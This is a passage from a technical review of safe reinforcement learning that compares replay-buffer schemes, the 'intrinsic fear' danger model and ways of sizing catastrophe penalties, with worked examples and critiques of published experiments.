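Their formula for p̃ can understate the effect, however, because it gives fresh experience a weight of 1 − v for every state and action. That weight is right only for the pair the agent is currently visiting. An action the agent seldom takes gets few fresh updates but is still replayed. Suppose v is 1 percent. While the agent keeps taking the risky action, replays make up 1 percent of that action's updates, its value drops to −0.01, and the agent switches to the safe action. If it then takes the risky action on only one step in 20, to explore, replays make up about 17 percent of that action's updates and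 its learned value falls to about −8. The bias grows after the agent switches, which makes the switch hard to reverse.

Szlak and Shamir tested the scheme in two small grid worlds, with v at 0.5 and β at 5, for 50,000 episodes. In the first world, some moves on the short route to the goal were gambles that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4. Other moves gave −1, and reaching the goal gave 150. The ordinary Q-learning agent took the short route, while the agent with biased replay went around the gambles. If half of an action's updates replay the loss, the agent values a gamble with a true average reward of 20 at −40.

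The second grid had a cliff between the start and the goal. Each move had a one in ten chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction, and a fall carried a penalty of 12. The ordinary Q-learning agent walked along the edge, while the agent with biased replay took a longer path further away. Two older methods each solved only one of the grids. The first magnifies negative errors and shrinks positive ones. Its agent avoided the gambles, but at the cliff it either walked along the edge or jumped off at once. The second plans for the worst possible outcome. Its agent handled the cliff but ignored the risk of the gambles, because moves on that grid never failed.

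These experiments show that biased replay can produce caution. They compare routes and don't measure forgetting, which isn't a problem when values are stored in a table. But the method treats variability as the sign of danger, so it would not flag an action that always ends in the same disaster, because the outcome doesn't vary.

### Keeping the emphasis without the distortion

Importance sampling, a common remedy for distorted odds, gives a smaller weight to updates from transitions that the agent draws too often. The weight is (1 / (N × P))^β, where N is the number of stored transitions and P is the chance of drawing this one. (This β is separate from the one in Szlak and Shamir's scheme.) At β = 1, the average update is the same as under uniform sampling, which cancels the extra emphasis on failures that a designer who fears forgetting wanted.

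Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof distinguish two effects of prioritised replay. It revisits some combinations of state and action more than others, which is usually desirable. It also favours the surprising outcomes stored for each combination, which makes them seem more common than they are. Their simplest correction uses the priorities to select a state and action, then picks at random among all the stored transitions that share them. A robot would often replay taking a step at the top of the stairs, but would see falls and safe steps in the proportions in which they occurred.

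They tested this on a slippery eight-by-eight grid with holes, where the reward was 100 for reaching the goal and -300 for falling into a hole. Near the end of training, agents with prioritised replay reached the goal in 62 percent of test episodes, compared with 86 percent under uniform sampling and 87 percent with the correction. In two simpler tasks, full importance weighting worked about as well as the correction. On the grid, results varied too much between runs to show which was better.

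The correction needs several stored transitions with the same state and action, which rarely exist when states are images. So for five simplified Atari games, the researchers used a separate network to group similar images. They also changed the training rewards so that 2 percent of positive rewards came with a loss of 30 while the average stayed the same. In Freeway, prioritised replay had an average score of 1.8 over training, compared with 49.1 for uniform sampling and 38.6 with the correction. In Space Invaders, prioritised replay scored 19.6, compared with 73.9 for uniform sampling and 75.6 with the correction. All three methods did about equally well in Breakout.

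Many catastrophes appear in the data as rare, large, random losses, so these results are a reason to avoid using plain prioritised replay to remember them. The evidence for the correction is weaker, because it did not clearly beat uniform sampling in any of the five games.

### Why oversampling disappointed with neural networks

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, a later version of the 2016 paper, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) tested the obvious alternative to their own method, a DQN that sampled catastrophic states more often. It did no better than the plain DQN, and they concluded that "the notion of a danger zone is necessary here".

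The evidence for this is thin because the paper covers the experiment in a single sentence, without giving the sampling rate, the number of runs or a count of catastrophes. It also doesn't specify whether the agent replayed only the final step before each catastrophe or the whole run-up. A higher rate might have worked if failures made up only 1 percent of each batch, but if they made up half, they may have crowded out the examples of good play that a balancing task needs.

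Distorted odds are an unlikely explanation, at least in Adventure Seeker, because replaying extra falls from the top of the hill should make the player turn back too early, not too late. How the true values change near the edge may matter more. A player a few steps from the edge can still turn round, so moving right from there barely reduces her expected return, and a perfectly trained Q-function discourages it only in the last step or two. A small error in the network is then enough to push the turning point over the edge. The danger model that succeeded starts penalising states farther from the edge, which leaves a margin for error.

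The agents being compared may also differ in more than their memory. Intrinsic fear penalises danger, which Adventure Seeker's own rewards do not. If the oversampling agent received no such penalty, the penalty could explain part of the difference in results. Lipton and colleagues argue that a large negative reward doesn't help a typical DQN because the failures eventually leave the replay buffer. That argument would not apply to an agent that received the large negative reward and also stored its failures permanently. They report no test of such an agent, though it would be the fairest rival to their method.

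*Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* addressed the periodic crashes of its simulated car by changing where episodes began. The researchers saved the starting position of every episode and added it to a catastrophe buffer if the episode ended with a negative reward. Each new episode then had a fixed probability of starting from a position in the buffer. The agent drove more cautiously as a result, but its average reward did not improve.

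Unlike replaying old transitions, restarting lets the agent face the dangerous situation again under its current policy and get a new outcome, sampled with the true probabilities. The method also works with algorithms that keep no replay buffer, such as PPO, which the researchers used. Its main limitation is that it needs a simulator, or a machine that someone can safely put back into a risky position.

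Several features of the test could explain the lack of improvement. The buffer held the start of each failed episode, not the moments before the crash, so the agent may have spent much of each restart on ordinary driving. Another vehicle moved at random, so some crashes may have been bad luck and would not happen again from the same start. Average reward is also a poor measure of safety here. The reward was -1 for a crash and +1 for reaching the target, so an agent with five fewer crashes and five fewer arrivals per hundred episodes would have the same average. The researchers do not report crashes separately, and they call their version naive.

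### What the ordinary buffer should keep

Replaying failures more often helps only if the rest of the memory still supports the task. De Bruin and colleagues compared two strategies on two simulated control problems that look much alike. One kept every experience and used prioritised sampling, while the other kept only the last 50 episodes and sampled them uniformly.

When the task was to swing a pendulum upright, keeping every experience worked far better than using a short memory. An agent with the short memory first learned to swing up in both directions, then settled on one as exploration declined. Its buffer filled with examples of that movement, and further training erased the other skill. When its preferred direction later changed, the agent had to act in states the network had not trained on for a long time, and learning could become unstable.

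The ranking reversed on the second task, which was to position a steel ball with four electromagnets. The force on the ball changes sharply with its position, so the network has to be very accurate in the states that the current policy visits. Old experience from other states interfered with this accuracy, and even much larger networks trained on all the experience did worse than small networks trained on recent data.

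To check that variety was the cause, the researchers replaced a fraction of the stored experiences with ones from randomly chosen states or actions, using the simulator to compute the results. This made learning much more stable for the pendulum. For the magnets, random states were harmful, but a carefully chosen fraction of random actions in ordinary states helped a little. An agent that needs precision near its usual operating point could therefore lose performance if much of its training consists of old failures from distant states. With a separate network for danger, the Q-network doesn't have to fit those failures.

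Surprise is also a poor basis for deciding what to store. *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (2018) tested four rules for choosing which experiences to keep while an agent learned a series of tasks. Keeping the most surprising or the most rewarding experiences led to catastrophic forgetting of earlier tasks, but keeping a sample that matched the overall distribution of experience, or one that covered as many different situations as possible, did not. The paper's explanation is that surprising experiences are those the network has not yet learned, so they do little to preserve what it has learned. A danger buffer that kept only the most surprising failures would have the same weakness.

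In *Remember and Forget for Experience Replay*, Novati and Koumoutsakos (2019) argue for relying less on old data. Their method skips the ordinary learning update for an experience when the current policy is much more or much less likely than the old one to take the recorded action. The threshold is a factor of five at the start of training and tightens later. The method made learning more stable and improved rewards on simulated robots, including a humanoid.

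Once an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, its current policy usually gives the fatal action a very low probability, so this rule would skip many of the examples that a danger buffer is meant to preserve. A second rule pulls the policy towards the behaviour recorded in the memory, even for experiences that the first rule skips. Adding old failures to the memory without changing the method would therefore pull the agent towards the actions that caused them.

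### Recent systems with a separate safety buffer

Several systems give safety data its own buffer, but they combine it with other protections. In *Look Before You Leap* (2021), Xu, Liu and colleagues divided the replay buffer into safe and unsafe parts to prevent forgetting. They also added this divided buffer to a version of Saunders and colleagues' blocking method. In most of their five tasks, this version could not reliably prevent catastrophes, but it had far fewer than an unprotected agent. Xu and colleagues credit the divided buffer for the difference. However, blocking also prevents catastrophes, and they did not test the blocking agent with an undivided buffer.

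*Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) describes a system that stores successful rescues instead of failures, used to train a four-legged robot as it walked through a real forest. Whenever the robot came within 1.2 metres of an obstacle, or its body was more than 15 centimetres too high or too low, a conventional controller took over until the robot was safe again. One buffer stored the robot's own attempts and another stored the controller's rescues, and every training batch drew from both. The agent can learn from a rescue what to do in a dangerous state, whereas a record of a crash only rules out one action.

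The robot completed 19 of 20 consecutive trips and never fell or collided. Real-DRL, a competing system from 2025, lost its balance on 7 trips, collided on 2 and completed 10. Model predictive shielding, another competitor, lost its balance 6 times, collided 4 times and also completed 10 trips.

These systems differed in more than the second buffer. Cai and colleagues also chose which memories to replay by their similarity to the robot's current situation and by how often and how recently similar ones had occurred. In risky states, they blended the controller's remembered actions into the robot's movements. In a simulated vehicle, agents that chose memories this way earned more reward than agents that drew them at random, and blending raised the reward further. Both comparisons kept the rescue buffer, so they don't show how much it contributes. Measuring that would require running the same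 robot with the same controller and storing everything in a single buffer.

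## Training a danger model and penalising what it flags

Intrinsic fear uses stored failures to train the danger model rather than feeding them back into the Q-network. The model's score then lowers the Q-network's targets.

### The algorithm

Lipton and colleagues begin with an empty replay buffer, danger buffer and safe buffer, and with two networks whose weights are small random numbers. At every step, the agent does the following:

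1. It takes a random action with probability ε, and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value.
2. It stores the transition in the replay buffer.
3. If the step ended in a catastrophe, it adds the last k_r states to the danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode to the safe buffer.
4. It works out the current fear factor, λ_t, which rises in a straight line from zero to its full value λ over a set number of steps, k_λ.
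5. It draws a batch from the replay buffer, subtracts λ_t times the danger score of each next state from the usual Q-learning target, and adjusts the Q-network.
6. It draws a second batch, half from the danger buffer and half from the safe buffer, and trains the danger model to output 1 for the dangerous states and 0 for the safe ones.

Lipton and colleagues' danger model is an ordinary classifier with the same design as the DQN, a single hidden layer of 128 units. If its output is d, its loss is −log d for a state from the danger buffer and −log(1 − d) for a state from the safe buffer. For a dangerous state, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, so confident mistakes have the largest effect on training.

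Lipton and colleagues mention that the danger model could share some layers with the DQN. That would save computation, but the shared layers would keep changing as the Q-network trained on safe experience. This could expose the danger model to some of the interference it is meant to avoid.

The agent computes the penalty when it draws a transition for training, not when it stores it. A step taken before the agent's first fall is therefore penalised later, once the danger model has learned to recognise the state it led to. The penalty acts only through training, so it does not stop the agent from entering a state with a high danger score, whereas Saunders and colleagues' blocking classifier would.

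### The learning target

For a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the full target y is

y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − λ_t × d(s′), if the episode continues

y = r − λ_t, if the episode ends in a catastrophe

y = r, if the episode ends for any other reason

with λ_t = min(λ, λ × t / k_λ), where t counts the steps since training began.

The third line is missing from the pseudocode, which treats every final state as a catastrophe and would therefore penalise a delivery robot for reaching its destination.

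The printed formulas also mistakenly omit the discount factor γ, which amounts to setting it to 1. A player in Adventure Seeker who never fell would then have an infinite expected return, and the estimates would grow without limit. So the experiments presumably used a discount, but Lipton and colleagues don't report its value.

The 2018 pseudocode also phases in the penalty inconsistently, applying the gradually rising λ_t to final states but the full λ to all others. Early in training, an agent built exactly to this pseudocode would receive almost no penalty for a fall but a penalty of up to λ for each step it survived. The 2016 pseudocode uses λ_t in both places, but a misplaced bracket makes it subtract the penalty from the state rather than from the state's value.

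The penalty in the corrected target works like a negative reward, so Q-learning passes it back to earlier states. A state whose best route crosses the danger zone loses value even if its own danger score is zero, so the agent can learn to turn round before it incurs any penalty.

### One update near the cliff

Suppose the player in Adventure Seeker stands at 0.97 and the discount factor is 0.99. Hovering around 0.9 forever would yield 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90, so let the Q-network's best estimate be 90 at both neighbouring positions. The fear factor has reached its full value of 40, and the danger model's scores, invented for this example, are 0.5 at position 0.98 and 0.2 at position 0.96. If the random noise is zero, the targets are as follows.

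| Move from 0.97 | New position | Danger score | Target without fear | Target with fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.97 + 0.99 × 90 = 90.07 | 90.07 − 20 = 70.07 |
| Left | 0.96 | 0.2 | 0.97 + 0.99 × 90 = 90.07 | 90.07 − 8 = 82.07 |

The two directions would be equal in this pair of updates without the fear penalty, which makes moving left better by 12. The gap will change with further training, because the estimates of 90 will come to include later penalties.

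If the player is at 0.99, moves right and falls, the target is 0.99 without fear and 0.99 − 40 = −39.01 with it. Even without fear, a fall is worth about 89 less than an ordinary step nearby. The plain DQN still kept falling, so the main problem is unlikely to have been that a fall lowered the target too little. The penalty matters more two or three steps earlier, where it creates the 12-point difference.

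### How the warning outlasts the fall

If a penalty applies only to falls, the Q-network can learn from it only through transitions that end in a fall, which a safe agent stops producing. The danger model's penalty applies to every step into the danger zone, even if the agent recovers.

Suppose that training on other parts of the hill gradually shifts the player's usual turning point from 0.93 to 0.97, so that she enters the danger zone on most trips. The danger model still gives these positions high scores because it has kept training on the old falls at every step. The next updates therefore lower the estimates for moving right, and the turning point shifts back. The Q-network has relearned the danger without another fall. Lipton and colleagues say the method is meant to work this way, so that a policy drifting close to a catastrophe meets the penalty in time to turn away.

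The Q-network can therefore still forget, but the danger model is less likely to, because half of every batch it trains on comes from past catastrophes, however long ago they happened.

The correction takes time. If the Q-network's estimates change so much that the player moves right at every step, she crosses a five-step zone while the agent makes only five updates, and their batches may not include any of the new transitions. The penalty works best when the policy drifts slowly and the agent often visits the edge of the zone. Adventure Seeker meets this condition because its rewards always draw the player uphill. A robot whose usual route stays far from the stairs might have no recent transitions near them in its replay buffer, so a sudden change in its policy could cause a fall before the penalty had any effect.

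An experiment by Xu and colleagues supports the view that penalising only the catastrophe itself isn't enough. Their unprotected agent used STEVE, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains partly on predicted outcomes. The agent lost 100 points for each catastrophe and, in three of the five tasks, earned 100 for reaching the target. Catastrophes kept accumulating after its performance had levelled off. Xu and colleagues link this to forgetting, but they did not test the agent with learning switched off, which would have separated forgetting from leftover exploration.

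### Why the penalty starts small

With very small random weights, the danger model outputs about 0.5 for any input. Applying the full fear factor of 40 from the start would therefore subtract about 20 from the target of every step in Adventure Seeker, where a step earns at most 1.

A penalty of equal size on every step favours ending the episode, even though it doesn't favour moving left or right. A fall is penalised by 40 once, while staying on the hill is penalised by 20 at every step, so three more steps add up to a larger penalty than a fall. An agent whose untrained danger model produces such a penalty would therefore have an incentive to jump.

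The phase-in limits this effect while the danger model learns. Lipton and colleagues raised the fear factor to 40 over the first 1,000 moves in Adventure Seeker. After 100 moves it was 4, so an untrained danger model would have subtracted 2 from each target. That is still more than the agent can earn in one step, but the game is so simple that the model can soon start learning from a few falls.

In Cart-Pole, where early episodes were too short to supply any safe states, the phase-in lasted a million steps. The same arithmetic may explain why training diverged without it. A danger model trained only on dangerous states will score everything near 1. Keeping the pole up gives a reward of 1 per step, so if λ is greater than 1, the penalty for each further step exceeds the reward, and the agent does best by dropping the pole quickly. Its episodes then stay short, the safe buffer stays empty,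 and the danger model has no safe states to train on. With a slow phase-in, the reward for balancing outweighs the penalty at the start, so the episodes can grow longer.

A fixed number of steps is only a rough guide to when the danger model is ready. A designer could instead keep the penalty at zero until both buffers contain enough states and the model separates dangerous states from safe ones in episodes it has not trained on.

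### What a danger score of 0.5 means

A classifier trained with this loss usually outputs an approximate probability. But the danger model trains on batches in which half the examples are dangerous, whatever the true proportion, so its output doesn't generally approximate the actual probability of danger.

Balanced batches give dangerous states, which are rare, a steady influence on training. If only 1 percent of visited states are dangerous, 72 percent of random batches of 32 contain no dangerous state. A model that gave every state a score near zero would also be right 99 percent of the time.

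Suppose an agent has made 100,000 state visits. The 1,000 that came shortly before a catastrophe are in the danger buffer, and the other 99,000 are in the safe buffer. The agent visited one particular state 1,000 times, and a catastrophe soon followed 10 of those visits, so the true risk there is 1 percent. Those 10 visits make up 1 percent of the danger buffer, and the other 990 make up 1 percent of the safe buffer. Batches drawn equally from the two buffers therefore contain this state equally often with each label, and the danger model learns to give it a score of 0.5.

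In general, let p be the true risk in a state and b the share of all visited states that are dangerous. A perfectly trained danger model outputs the score d for which

d / (1 − d) = [ p / (1 − p) ] × [ (1 − b) / b ]

With b at 1 percent, the last factor is 99. The table shows the effect on the penalty at a fear factor of 40.

| True risk | Danger score | Penalty from the score | Penalty from the true risk |
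|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 3.6 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 0.84 | 33.6 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 36.7 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 39.6 | 20 |

To recover the true risk, a designer can use

p = b × d / [ b × d + (1 − b) × (1 − d) ]

With b at 1 percent, a score of 0.5 gives 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.495), which is 1 percent. The designer can also correct the training by multiplying the loss on dangerous examples by 2b and the loss on safe ones by 2(1 − b). Xu and colleagues took a similar approach, sampling the safe and unsafe parts of their replay buffer equally and then using importance weights to compensate for the bias.

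Both corrections require a value for b. If every episode ends in a catastrophe, b is roughly the fear radius divided by the average length of an episode. In Cart-Pole, with a radius of 20, b is 1 percent if the pole stays up for 2,000 steps on average. If the agent improves until episodes last 20,000 steps, b falls towards 0.1 percent as the new data accumulates. A state whose true risk is still 1 percent would then score 0.91 instead of 0.5, so its penalty would almost double with no change in λ.

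The distortion doesn't affect the ranking of states, since a higher true risk always gives a higher score. It matters little if the designers choose λ by trial and error on a single task, because their choice will partly compensate for it. It does matter if they calculate λ from the harm a catastrophe would do, reuse λ on another task, or show the score to an operator as a probability.

The same issue arises when an alarm is set to sound whenever the score passes a fixed threshold. If the danger model is trained on balanced batches and b is 1 percent, a threshold of 0.25 corresponds to a true risk of 0.3 percent, and one of 0.95 to a true risk of 16 percent.

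Correcting the score is not always an improvement, because exaggerating small risks helps create the graded zone that warns the agent early. In the more successful Cart-Pole runs, the danger model often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5. With b at 1 percent, these scores would correspond to true risks of only 0.1 to 1 percent, so a penalty based on the true risk would nearly vanish in that zone. A designer who corrects the scores therefore has to choose λ again.

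Even a corrected score differs from the expected harm of the next step. A single catastrophe raises the scores of all k_r states before it, so the agent is penalised several times for the same event.

### Results in five environments

Lipton and colleagues compared a plain DQN with one with intrinsic fear. The 2016 version of their work covered Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole, and the 2018 version added the Atari games Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway. In Asteroids, the player pilots a ship, earns points for shooting asteroids and loses a life in a collision. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, earns a point only for reaching the other side, and goes back to the start if a car hits the chicken.

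| Environment | Fear radius | Fear factor | Result with intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | 5 | 40 | Every agent stopped falling within 14 runs |
| Cart-Pole | 20 | Not reported | Far fewer catastrophes than the plain DQN |
| Seaquest | 5 | 0.5 | Higher reward, similar rate of catastrophes |
| Asteroids | 5 | 0.5 | Clearly better than the plain DQN |
| Freeway | 5 | 0.5 | Learned to cross, while the plain DQN scored nothing |

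Intrinsic fear worked most clearly in Adventure Seeker, where every agent that had it reached what Lipton and colleagues call immortality within 14 runs, apparently meaning episodes. After that, the player stayed on the hill indefinitely, and her reward grew too large to plot. Noise in her movements means she could fall from anywhere, but if she turns back at 0.94, it would take a random jolt of more than five standard deviations to make her fall on the next step.

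Cart-Pole is a better test because its states have four dimensions and the catastrophe can happen in four ways. The agents with intrinsic fear again did much better, but Lipton and colleagues don't report that these agents stopped failing altogether.

In Seaquest, the agents with intrinsic fear earned significantly more reward than the plain DQN but lost lives at about the same rate. They seemed to lose fewer at first, but later had more catastrophes in return for more points. Lipton and colleagues say the interplay between the reward signals needs further study.

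The penalty may have been too small to deter the agent from taking risks. Suppose the danger model gave a score of 1 to each of the five states before a lost life and to the moment of the loss. At a fear factor of 0.5, the penalties would add up to 3. If a risky manoeuvre earned more than that on average, the agent would still gain by attempting it. Perhaps early caution kept the agent alive long enough to learn to shoot well, and the extra points then outweighed the penalty. The experiment did not test this, but it does show that a learned aversion to danger can raise an agent's score without making it safer, so Seaquest would have looked like a success for the method if judged only by rewards.

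The Freeway result is also hard to interpret as a safety result. Over a few thousand episodes, a DQN that explored at random never got the chicken across, so it had no reward to learn from and no safe crossing behaviour to forget. The danger model gave the agent a second signal by distinguishing positions near a car from positions away from one. This may have helped the agent survive long enough to reach the other side and discover the points. The result is still somewhat surprising, since a chicken that only avoided cars could stay on the pavement.

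### How strong the evidence is

The results for the two simple games fit the theory well. However, Lipton and colleagues mention multiple runs but do not say how many, so it is hard to judge how much the results depend on luck. This matters most in Cart-Pole, where the early runs varied widely.

The experiments also changed several things at once. An agent with intrinsic fear has an extra network, a permanent record of failures and a penalty that the plain DQN lacks. A useful control would be an agent whose danger model trains on randomly shuffled labels, so that its penalties carry no information about danger. If that agent's score in Freeway also improved, the benefit there would have come from disturbing the agent's behaviour rather than from information about cars.

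Lost lives in Atari games are a weak substitute for catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues point out that the games contain no real catastrophes, because researchers don't mind if their agents die millions of times while learning. They therefore had to declare certain outcomes catastrophic, and required their agents to avoid them whatever the effect on the score. Lipton and colleagues counted lost lives as catastrophes but judged success partly by reward. The method also requires that good play keep clear of danger, which may not be true in Seaquest, where a good player may have to go where the fish are.

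Researchers have developed much stronger agents since 2016, when the plain DQN was a common baseline, but that alone doesn't make the problem obsolete. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers waited until an agent stopped improving, then copied its value network into a new agent that continued from there. The new agent made further progress in most games. The gains held across many algorithms, and neither a larger network nor longer training of a single agent reproduced them, which points to interference between parts of the same game as the cause.

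In most of the games, training on one segment also sharply increased prediction errors elsewhere. These experiments measured scores and prediction errors, not catastrophes, and did not include a danger model. They make it plausible that a stronger agent could also benefit from a danger model, but they are not evidence that intrinsic fear would work in such an agent.

### Later tests of similar ideas

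Xu and colleagues provide the most informative later evidence. They trained four networks to predict catastrophes and used the networks' average output as a penalty. In their PuckWorld task, an agent must move a puck to a random target without entering a forbidden area in the middle, which about a quarter of direct routes cross. The reward is 100 for reaching the target and −100 for entering the area, so an agent that ignored the danger would average 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100 = 50.

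They varied only the penalty, so every version of the system still replaced actions likely to lead to a catastrophe. Without a penalty, the agent averaged more than 50, but its results varied widely and it never found the best policy. When the penalty equalled the predicted probability of a catastrophe, the agent learned faster but still occasionally tried to enter the forbidden area. Making the penalty up to 100 times larger close to the area reduced catastrophes but made the task harder to learn. Extending this larger penalty to states with lower predicted risk slowed learning further without preventing more catastrophes.

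The original work lacked this kind of comparison, in which only the penalty changed between versions. Xu and colleagues repeated their experiments with five random seeds. The comparison shows that a learned danger penalty can improve a system that already replaces dangerous actions, but not how well the penalty would work on its own. They labelled only the forbidden area as dangerous, not the steps leading up to it, and did not include intrinsic fear among the methods they compared.

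A danger classifier can also fail in new environments. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents in a limited number of environments and tested them in new ones. Some agents that had performed perfectly in training failed dangerously in the tests. Averaging several networks and adding a classifier that blocked dangerous actions significantly reduced catastrophes in a simple gridworld, but similar methods did not in CoinRun, a more complicated platform game.

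In CoinRun, disagreement among the networks still helped to predict whether a catastrophe would happen within a few steps, and so to decide when to ask a person for help. Kenton and colleagues tested blocking rather than a penalty in the learning target, but intrinsic fear also depends on being able to recognise danger in unfamiliar places. All five of Lipton and colleagues' comparisons counted catastrophes in the environment where the agent was training, so none tested this ability.

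*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the fear signal both to actions likely to end in danger and to actions whose outcomes are highly uncertain. A classifier trained only on past catastrophes may give an unfamiliar road a low score because nothing has gone wrong there yet. Including uncertainty in the signal can discourage the agent from rushing into it. The method also limits the average level of fear and treats the penalty weight λ as the multiplier that enforces this limit, instead of fixing λ in advance.

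## Choosing the size of the penalty

The fear factor, λ, determines how much reward an agent will give up to avoid danger. Lipton and colleagues used 40 in Adventure Seeker and 0.5 in the Atari games, but they give no rule for choosing it. Other researchers have worked out how large the penalty has to be and why making it much larger causes other problems.

### Too small and too large

Suppose a robot earns 10 for each delivery. A shortcut beside a staircase ends in a fall 5 percent of the time, so the shortcut earns 9.5 on average. A longer route never leads to a fall but takes more time, which lowers its value to 8. The danger model's scores add up to 0.8 on an average trip by the shortcut, falls included. They add up to 0.3 on the longer route, because some doorways there look a little like stairs. Without discounting, the robot's options have these values:

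| λ | Shortcut | Longer route | Staying put | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 0 | Shortcut |
| 10 | 1.5 | 5 | 0 | Longer route |
| 40 | −22.5 | −4 | 0 | Staying put |

The robot takes the longer route for any λ between 3 and about 27. That range depends on the danger model as much as on the rewards. If false alarms raise the longer route's total from 0.3 to 0.7, no λ makes the robot choose that route, because the shortcut is best up to a λ of about 12 and staying put is best above that. The designer then has to improve the danger model.

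A large penalty can also disrupt training. The Q-network minimises squared errors, so an estimate that is wrong by 400 produces a gradient 100 times as large as one that is wrong by 4, and the same weights determine the estimates for other states. The gradual phase-in that Lipton and colleagues used also helps limit this disruption.

### A penalty that makes disaster the worst option

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) calculate a penalty large enough that the best policy never chooses an action that leads to disaster. They treat an unsafe state as one the agent can never leave, where it receives a reward of −C at every step. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet unsafe but every sequence of actions from it leads to an unsafe state. A car driving too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian is in such a state.

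Suppose disaster follows at most H steps after it becomes unavoidable, and ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max. At best, an action that makes disaster unavoidable earns r_max for H steps and −C for ever after, which is worth

[ r_max × (1 − γ^H) − C × γ^H ] / (1 − γ)

A safe action leaves the agent able to stay safe for ever. At worst it earns r_min at every step, which is worth r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is always better if the first value is below the second, which rearranges to

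C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

The episode can end when the agent reaches the unsafe state, with a single penalty of C / (1 − γ). This has the same discounted value as keeping the agent there and giving it a penalty of C at every step. The table gives both penalties for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99.

| H | C per step | Equivalent lump sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 5.2 |
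| 20 | 0.22 | 22 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 200 | 6.46 | 646 |

The penalty grows quickly with H because discounting reduces the weight the agent gives to a distant disaster. A disaster 200 steps away gets only 13 percent of its full weight. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 lowers the lump sum for 200 steps from 646 to about 222.

The required penalty depends on where the rewards lie as well as how widely they vary. If they run from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, the lump sum for H = 20 rises from 22 to 122. An agent that loses reward at every step benefits from ending the episode early, so the penalty must also cancel that benefit.

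The formula is off by one step. Thomas and colleagues start counting H from the state after the fatal action, but the agent also collects a reward for the fatal action itself. A strict version would use H + 1, which raises the lump sum for H = 20 from 22.3 to 23.5.

The bound is sufficient but often larger than an agent needs, because it compares the best possible reckless policy with the worst possible safe one. In Adventure Seeker, for example, a player with exact value estimates would need no penalty. The bound also does not specify how much extra penalty would compensate for a network's errors.

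It also assumes that the designers can specify the unsafe states and that each action has only one possible result. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes. They count an action as acceptable if the agent can keep the later chance of disaster below p, and assume that every other action leads to disaster within H steps with probability at least q. The formula then works only if q × γ^H is greater than p. However, they also remark that q can't exceed p, in which case no penalty would be large enough. The extension therefore needs every unacceptable action to be much riskier than p. With p at 1 percent, q at 50 percent and H at 20, the lump sum is 148 instead of 22, because a reckless agent now escapes disaster up to half the time.

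Their practical algorithm learns a model of the environment, uses it to imagine 10 steps ahead, and recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. They tested it on four simulated robots, where a violation usually meant falling over. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright so that the reward did not already encode safety. Over five runs per method, their robots earned at least as much reward as robots trained with four existing safety methods, and committed far fewer violations. When they fixed C by hand instead, larger values led to fewer violations but slower learning.

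### The smallest penalty that is always enough

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) looked for the mildest penalty that makes the best policy as safe as possible, whatever the other rewards are. They studied tasks without discounting in which every episode ends in either a safe or an unsafe final state. When outcomes are partly random, it may be impossible to avoid disaster completely, so they call a policy safe if it minimizes the chance of an unsafe ending.

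Their penalty depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter, D, is the longest time that any policy takes on average to finish an episode. The controllability, here written K, is the smallest difference between two policies in their chance of finishing safely. (Policies that are equally safe have to be left out, or K would be zero.) The reward for an unsafe ending should be below

(R_min − R_max) × D / K

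or below R_min, if that is lower. A reckless policy can gain at most about (R_max − R_min) × D in ordinary rewards over an episode. Choosing it over a safer policy raises the chance of the penalty by at least K, so the penalty times K has to exceed that gain.

In their simplest example, each step carries a penalty of 1, the goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than for an ordinary step, the agent goes there because it ends the episode sooner. D is 2 and K is 1, so the formula gives −2, and any penalty larger than 2 makes the agent go to the goal instead. If the agent's choices changed its chance of a safe ending by only a tenth as much, the penalty would have to be ten times as large.

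The formula is best read as a guarantee for the worst case. Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that any milder penalty makes the best policy unsafe for every reward function, which is too strong. If the goal were one step away and the unsafe state two steps away, the agent would go to the goal without any extra penalty.

Calculating D and K requires knowledge of every policy, so their algorithm instead sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest state values the agent has estimated so far. This effectively assumes that K is 1. If accidents continue, the estimates near the hazard fall, which widens the difference and increases the penalty. The rule puts no upper limit on the penalty, so unavoidable accidents could make it grow indefinitely. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the same rule as a method that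 adds no new settings to tune.

The original experiments included a grid with a patch of lava, where the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step. The environment replaced a quarter of the agent's moves with random ones. The researchers compared fixed penalties between 0 and 5, averaging over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes. Small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When the researchers made more of the moves random, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer paths. It still failed more often than before, because it started next to the lava.

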